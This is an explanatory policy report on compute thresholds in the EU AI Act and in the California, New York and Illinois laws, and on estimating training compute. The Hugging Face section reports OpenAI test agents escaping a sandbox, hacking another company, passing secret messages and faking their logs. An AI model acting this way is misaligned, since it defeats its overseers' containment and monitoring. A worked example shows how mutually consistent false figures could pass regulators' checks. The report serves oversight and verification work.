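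The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, but neither has to notify. The developer never crossed the threshold, and the other company does not become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. If the developer had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still classify the model if it found out.

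### What the technical documentation must contain

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. Providers must keep technical documentation for each model up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. *Annex XI* (2024) requires the documentation to include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, other relevant training details, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

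So, unlike under the American scheme, a developer that believes it is under the threshold should still have a compute figure on file. The main exception is for open-source models without systemic risk, whose providers do not have to keep this documentation if they publish the parameters and certain other information. A developer that publishes this information and puts its open-source model at 9×10^24 FLOP therefore does not have to submit a notification or keep a technical file, even though officials might well want to check a figure so near the threshold.

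The energy figure could serve as a check on the declared compute only if it comes from a meter or an electricity bill, since a given amount of computing on given chips uses a roughly predictable amount of electricity. But Annex XI allows a provider that does not know its energy consumption to calculate it from the compute, and a figure calculated this way will agree with the declared compute even if the declaration is wrong.

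The Commission automatically receives the compute figure only for models over the threshold, in a notification. The AI Office receives the technical documentation only if it asks, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Companies that build products on a model automatically receive separate documentation, which covers items such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, and training data. The Commission does not list training compute or energy among these items. The public gets a summary of the training content.

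### The Code of Practice form

Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that gathers the required information in one place. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, says the form has one section on computational resources during training and another on energy consumption during training and use. Companies that sign the code must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model reaches the market.

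Other entries on the form help officials check the compute figure. IBF Solutions' copy, *Model Documentation Form*, has a field for the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. Dastra's copy has a field for the amount of training data and gives 1.5×10^13 tokens as an example of the more precise answer. Parameters and tokens are the main inputs for estimating compute from a model's design, so an official can make a rough estimate from these entries and compare it with the reported total.

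That comparison would catch a misplaced power of ten or a missing training stage, but is much less likely to catch a deliberate lie, because the provider supplies all the numbers and can make them consistent. Article 53 allows the Commission to prescribe methods of measurement and calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". But under the 2025 guidelines, providers choose their own method, which makes figures from different companies harder to compare.

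### Whether the Commission can demand raw training logs

The Commission's most useful power for checking a compute figure is in Article 91. The Commission can request the documentation the Act requires a provider to write, "or any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it requires and set a deadline.

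Article 91 does not mention training logs, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. Compliance with the duty to notify depends on how many operations a provider used, and a training log is among the best records of that number. A provider could argue that a table of monthly totals is enough, because Article 91 refers to information rather than original files. Such a table might satisfy a routine request, but not one made because officials have reason to doubt the totals, since they would be asking in order to check the provider's own summary. Protecting trade secrets is not a good ground for refusal either, since the Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential.

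The log may also no longer exist. Article 53 requires a provider to document the training process but not to keep the raw records behind the documentation, and the code's ten-year rule applies to versions of the form. A provider that routinely deleted its logs could therefore hand over a complete technical file and have no logs to provide. A request made soon after the notification would be much more likely to obtain them.

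Article 92 also lets the European Commission evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, the Commission may ask for access to the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the same levels of access that the provider's employees have. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

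These powers are mainly for testing what a model can do. An examiner with access to the parameters could count them exactly, but could not tell from them how many training tokens the developer used or how many samples it generated and discarded. The hosting infrastructure runs the finished model and may be far from the chips that trained it. Employee-level access might include the company's training records, but a provider could reply that Article 92 concerns access to the model. The regulation mentions logging only in a clause that lets the Commission have the provider switch off logging of the Commission's own access. Article 91 is the firmer basis for requesting training logs.

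Both articles apply to the provider. If the provider rented its chips, officials could ask it for bills and usage records, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act authorizes officials to get data directly from the cloud company. They also warned that comparing a provider's own estimates with one another would not detect fraudulent reporting.

### Fines and deadlines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to intentional and negligent breaches, including failing to answer a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider can therefore be fined for carelessly reporting a wrong compute figure, which gives it a reason to keep the records behind the figure.

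The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a general maximum of ten years. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the 2026 regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

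Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, after the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. But the Commission says in its overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, that the threshold is under review. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

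Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they thought the present one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They were very unsure how many it would cover, and their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require the list to give their training compute.

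If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the Act would probably no longer presume that most of Anthropic's recent models pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to classify them individually on other evidence.

The Commission's best-known inquiries so far reportedly concern how Anthropic and OpenAI contain their models, not whether they declared their training compute correctly. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) described earlier questions to both companies about how they contain and test their models.

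One dispute in those cases is whether the Act's research exemption puts the companies' internal testing beyond the Commission's reach, as some lawyers argue. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will also find it harder to demand compute figures for models that a company trains but never releases.

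## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, binding duties that depend on training compute now come from state laws. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits and keep a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that still applies only above a compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,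 which compares state bills up to June 2026, describes a similar outcome across the country, with the strictest proposals failing and those close to existing industry practice becoming law.

### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. Because the definition includes intended compute, a developer has duties from the start of a run, even though the total may not pass 10^26 until months later.

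California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so developers must add successive runs together. The 2024 federal draft did not settle whether they had to.

SB 53's definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that used 9×10^25 operations for training and 2×10^25 to generate private synthetic data would be over 10^26 by the Commission's method, but in California it could argue for 9×10^25 and treat itself as exempt. SB 53 also doesn't prescribe an estimation method or set a margin of error.

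The definition is unclear for companies that modify someone else's model. If a company takes a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is defined by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used only 1% of the threshold, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule is clearer for such companies.

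SB 53 then classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million, so a well-funded startup could train a frontier model while earning very little.

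Such a startup would have to publish a short report with each new frontier model, report certain serious incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

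### No duty to state a compute figure

SB 53 does not require developers to state how much compute they used to train a model. The report that accompanies a new frontier model must give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to include training compute in the safety framework, which covers ten subjects including cybersecurity and internal governance, or in incident reports.

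Each developer therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. A company that concludes it is below 10^26 operations files nothing and doesn't have to explain its calculation. In the EU, by contrast, most developers below the threshold must still keep technical documentation that includes training compute. When a developer publishes a redacted document, SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law doesn't require it to keep training logs or records of chip use.

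Suppose a large developer announces that a new model took 9×10^25 operations to train, when the true total was 1.2×10^26. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework, so a wrong compute figure would not obviously fall under it. Failing to publish the documents required for a frontier model would be the clearer violation. To win a penalty, the state's attorney general would have to prove in court that the model was over the threshold, using records that SB 53 did not require the developer to keep.

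At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments later brought it close to California's law. The New York law gives developers less time than California's to report most incidents and sets a higher penalty for repeated violations.

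| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main filings | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Safety framework, incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
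| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's law, SB 315, also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a reportable incident identically. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in New York's and Illinois's. They also criticised some state laws for restricting the sharing of what companies report about internal use, since federal officials may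 be better placed to act on it than a state agency in Illinois.

### The yearly review of the definitions

The 10^26 figure could change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature.

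The law lists what the department must take into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a preference for matching a federal definition if it fits the law's purposes
- comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
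- whether people other than the developer can verify that it is covered.

A training-compute threshold lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, and it is fairly simple to apply, apart from disputes over what to count. Its weakness is that outsiders can't readily verify it. The department must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", but outsiders can't currently see a developer's chip records or training logs, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare a figure to compare with an outside estimate.

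Revenue is easier to verify, at least for listed companies with audited accounts, but it reveals little about what a company has trained. If the law defined frontier models by their scores on capability tests, outsiders could repeat the tests on a released model. However, the developer couldn't be sure of the scores before training, and outsiders couldn't test a model it hadn't released. For the same reasons, California would find it difficult to copy the current federal framework, which relies on classified cyber tests.

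The department could still use compute and improve verification by recommending that every developer that trains a model with more than, say, 5×10^25 operations file the total and explain how it was calculated. This would create a record for the models nearest the threshold, where an error matters most. But the review concerns three definitions, and a new filing duty would need a wider amendment.

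### Employees who report violations

Since the state receives no logs, it may first learn about an undeclared run from someone who worked on it. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

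Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

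These protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The restriction matters particularly for compute. The engineer who schedules jobs on a training cluster may know that a run reached 1.2×10^26 operations, while a member of the safety team knows only the figure in an internal summary. The engineer is probably not a covered employee and so could not rely on SB 53's new provisions. The engineer would still have some protection for reporting a suspected violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

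A report of this kind can give the attorney general a reason to request records and help investigators decide which ones to request. It can't establish the total by itself, and it depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to risk their career to report it. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

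The law's first major test concerned an incident report. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reported that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack took more than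 17,000 automated actions.

An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research added details in August. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May but limited the investigators to 18 days of activity. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

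On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow meant the threshold for a reportable incident, which is separate from the compute threshold.

### Which part of the definition was missing

Commentators give different reasons for this result. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In proposals described below, OpenAI treats the gap as affecting models still in training or evaluation. Arnold and Llerena put more weight on the type of harm, and their explanation fits the text of the statute best.

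SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

No one has reported harm of this kind from the Hugging Face attack. The remaining category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

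Compute could have mattered, because developers have to report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They are encouraged to report incidents involving other models, and Anthropic has said that many of its 2026 models fell below that threshold. But neither Snow's statement nor the other accounts gave compute as the reason in OpenAI's case.

The reporting duty isn't limited to models on the market, and the state's incident form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. The fact that the model was unreleased therefore doesn't explain the result either. A model partway through training is a harder case because it may not yet have used 10^26 operations.

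The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED described. It covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena thought the test arguably fell outside the exclusion. In July they were less sure that the agents had been deceptive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. The later findings about secret messages and faked logs make deception much easier to argue.

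The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. An official could still have concluded that it met this requirement. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, provided the potential harm is large enough, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The emergency office told Mission Local only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that it was considering severity.

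A mandatory report needs to include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The emergency office couldn't have learned from such a report how much compute went into the unreleased model, or how much more capable it was than the released one.

California has since pursued the case by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information on model security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

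### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to extend the law so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

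That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well. It probably wouldn't cover a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that competitors might have more trouble affording the new safeguards than OpenAI. OpenAI's request would not add a compute figure to any filing.

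The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on September 18, asked the Government Operations Agency to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and independent verification of the documents developers file. It also raised the possibility of placing outside verifiers inside large frontier developers' laboratories. California had just passed a law to certify outside verifiers, and the order gave the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the application criteria.

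Under the agency's recommendations, released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

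The main recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refer to standards for "all AI companies" and do not include a new compute threshold. If lawmakers took "all" literally, training compute would no longer determine who has to meet the baseline standards, though it could still determine who has to publish a safety framework.

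Independent verification during training could improve the reliability of compute figures more than a new threshold would. A verifier working inside a laboratory could check the developer's total against its training logs and chip records while they still exist. But the executive order refers to periodic audits and safety evaluations, so the legislature would need to include compute records in the verifier's task.

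*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's advice on the definitions is due at the start of that month.

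## Calculating training compute from a model's design and from its hardware

Developers calculate the number of operations in a large training run in one of two ways. One is to multiply the operations the model's design requires for each token by the number of tokens. The other is to multiply the operations the chips could have performed at full speed by the share of that speed the chips reached. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods but calls the design-based one more precise and often preferable.

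### Counting from the design

For an ordinary language model, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Nearly all of a model's computation consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, the stage in which the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass therefore takes two operations per parameter per token.

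In the backward pass, the software works back from the prediction error to find out how to change each parameter. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, attributes this to two calculations that the software makes at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. The forward pass takes two, for a total of six.

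Updating each parameter takes a few more operations, but this happens only once per training step. A step in a large run covers millions of tokens, so the updates add very little compute per token. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, the software can skip the calculation used to update them, and Erben and colleagues count four operations for each of those parameters instead of six.

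Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, makes a good worked example because the company published the inputs for both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's paper gives the same total. Anyone can confirm the parameter count, because Meta released the model. Anyone can also calculate it from the dimensions in the paper, which give about 402 billion parameters in the model's 126 layers and 4 billion in the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. Outsiders can't count the training tokens in either of these ways.

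The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the same passage. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and the compute they need per token grows with the length of the passage. As a fraction of the compute the formula counts, attention is roughly the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama's width is 16,384. For most of its training, passages were 8,192 tokens long, so attention added about 4%. At the 131,072 tokens that Meta reached in the final stages, it would add 67%.

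Meta used only about 800 billion tokens for this long-passage training, so the effect on the total is small. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these 800 billion. If they don't, the extra tokens add another 5% to the total, before counting the compute used for attention.

The European Commission's guidelines misstate the condition for ignoring attention compute. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because their models' width was much greater than a twelfth of the passage length. The Commission's footnote instead compares passage length with the number of parameters, and any model with a billion parameters passes that test however long its passages are. A developer that trained mostly on very long passages could follow the footnote and omit much of its compute, although its estimate would still have to meet the 30% margin.

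### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's blocks of parameters. For these models, the developer should count only the parameters that are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.3×10^24 FLOP.

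Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1×10^25, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly put the model over the EU threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the "total number of model parameters", but the Commission offers it only for "some dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. An official checking a declaration therefore needs the active parameter count as well as the total.

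### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model, which already combines the number of chips with the time. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at full speed the chips would have performed:

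30.84 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The design-based total of 3.8×10^25 is 35% of that, but Meta's paper reports higher utilisation: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when training on the longest passages. At 41%, the hardware-based estimate is 4.5×10^25, 19% more than the design-based total.

Lost time probably explains about half of the gap. Meta's percentages describe how fast the chips worked while training was running, but the chip-hours presumably include stoppages. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, most of them due to faulty hardware, and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives an overall utilisation of 37% and a total of about 4.05×10^25.

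Attention accounts for much of the remaining difference, assuming that Meta counted it when calculating utilisation, as engineers usually do. Including it raises the design-based estimate to about 3.95×10^25, within 3% of the hardware-based one. The model card also gives only one total of hours per model, so some of those hours may have gone to post-training.

The attention figure also depends on which comparisons between tokens are counted. Nvidia counts 2.17×10^16 operations for each passage of 8,192 tokens, or 4.1×10^25 over the whole run. This is more than *CWM*'s formula gives, apparently because Nvidia counts comparisons between every pair of tokens, while *CWM* counts only comparisons with earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Under that rule, a developer could leave attention out of Llama's total if it used *CWM*'s count,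 but not if it used Nvidia's, because attention would then add about 9%.

To save memory, some developers also discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter from six to eight, an increase of a third. The Forum excludes the repeated operations from training compute because they don't improve the model's capability. This exclusion makes little difference for Llama, since Meta avoided the technique on passages of 8,192 tokens.

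Utilisation is the least certain input when a developer has to assume it. The Commission's worked examples use 50%. Using 50% for Llama 3.1 405B would give 5.5×10^25 FLOP, 45% more than the design-based estimate.

Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model in the same family, falls below the EU threshold by one method and above it by the other. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the calculation from its design gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The model card lists 7 million H100 hours, so the calculation from hardware, at 41% utilisation, gives 1.02×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

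The 70B model's hours and tokens imply a utilisation of only 25%. Meta trained its smaller models on a different type of network, but says it tuned both networks to perform equally well. The chips may have worked less efficiently on this model, or the hours may include work not reflected in the token count. An official would need Meta's records to find out which.

### When agreement between the two methods is evidence

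The design-based and hardware-based estimates may match because both come from the same calculation. Training software doesn't usually measure how many operations the chips perform. Under Nvidia's formula for utilisation, an engineer divides the number of operations that the model's design requires for a training step by the step time, the number of chips and their peak speed. If the developer then puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, which multiplies it by the same time, number of chips and peak speed, those terms cancel out and leave only the design-based estimate. The two results will then agree even if the token count is false.

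Suppose Meta had wanted to keep its 405B model under the EU threshold and claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens. The design-based estimate would be 9.7×10^24 FLOP. With the true chip-hours, utilisation would be 9%, and an official would have good reason to ask questions, since Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. But if Meta had also declared only 7.9 million chip-hours, utilisation would be back at 35% and the declared figures would be consistent with each other.

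To expose this, the official would need the chip-hours from a separate record, such as a cloud company's bill. The official can get the parameter count from the model, the token count from the records of the system that supplied the training data, and the utilisation from timing a short stretch of training on the same chips. Agreement among these inputs is stronger evidence when there are more of them that the developer can't adjust together.

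Meta's paper and model card fall well short of this standard because the same company wrote both, but their figures are consistent enough to rule out some careless errors. The chip-hours correspond to about 78 days on 16,384 chips, which is long enough to include the 54-day period in the paper. The token count also fits the training schedule. Meta processed 4 million tokens per step at first, then 8 million, and then 16 million after the first 2.87 trillion tokens. At those batch sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.15 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in the paper's schedule.

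Even if the chip-hours are genuine, they leave a wide range of possible training compute. At 20% to 60% utilisation, Llama's chip-hours imply between 2.2×10^25 and 6.6×10^25 FLOP. This range rules out a claim of 9.7×10^24 FLOP and shows that the model was below 10^26 FLOP, but it is too wide to distinguish 3.8×10^25 from 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Llama, this gives 4.1×10^25. The mean is a sensible single figure when both estimates are made honestly, but an official looking for false declarations should compare the original estimates, because averaging hides the difference.

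For that purpose, the study suggests treating a difference of more than ten times as implausible. That margin is too lenient for checking declarations against a reporting threshold. In the invented case above, the true chip-hours would give a hardware-based estimate of 4.5×10^25, which is less than five times the false figure, so the declaration would pass.

### Items that developers can reasonably count differently

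The discussion of both methods so far covers a single run with clear boundaries, but much of the disagreement about a total is about which work to count. The EU guidelines settle some of these questions, while the state laws provide much less guidance.

**Failed runs.** The Frontier Model Forum excludes the compute used for versions of a model that the developer discards, since the final model doesn't contain them. Erben and colleagues agree. Chip-hours still include this compute unless someone separates the jobs. It can also be hard to tell what a developer has discarded. At each stage of post-training, for example, Meta averaged the parameters of models from several experiments with different data and settings. Those models contributed to the final one, so the compute used for the experiments counts.

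A developer might instead train five versions from the same checkpoint and keep only the best. The Forum's rule doesn't count the compute used to train the other four. Yet those versions helped produce the result in much the same way as rejected samples of synthetic data, which the EU does count.

Developers train many small models to choose a design before a large run. Meta's experiments used between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. Even a hundred of the largest would add up to 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of the 405B model's total. Leaving these experiments out of the compute count would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

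**Generated data.** A model generating training data for another model runs only forward passes, which take about two operations per token for each of the generating model's parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind policy staff, generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Much of the data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published, so anyone adding this compute to phi-4's total would have to guess that number.

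Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the small "student" model, training the large "teacher", and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student copies. Including the teacher's training can greatly increase the total. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. Adding the teacher's 3.8×10^25 FLOP to the 70B model's 6.3×10^24 would give the smaller model a total of 4.4×10^25, far over the EU threshold.

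A student model gets some of its ability from its teacher's training, which is a reason to include that compute in the student's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. But one teacher can train many students, and adding its full training compute to each would count the same operations repeatedly. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training compute benefits a particular student. Leaving out the teacher's training is therefore the more workable rule, even though it makes the student's total a weaker guide to its capabilities.

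**Reinforcement-learning samples.** A developer could count only the updates to the model, at six operations per parameter per token, or could also count generating the model's attempts, at two operations. If another model scores the attempts, it needs its own forward passes, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also estimates at about two operations per parameter per token. Some methods add a "critic", another model that predicts at each token how well an attempt is going.

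Generating attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the moves depended on the state of the model at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

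This item was small for older language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of the post-training methods for Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, a negligible amount. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also reported that developers were increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months.

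**Number formats.** The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. But in the hardware-based method, the developer must use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed, so using the figure for the wrong format can double or halve the result.

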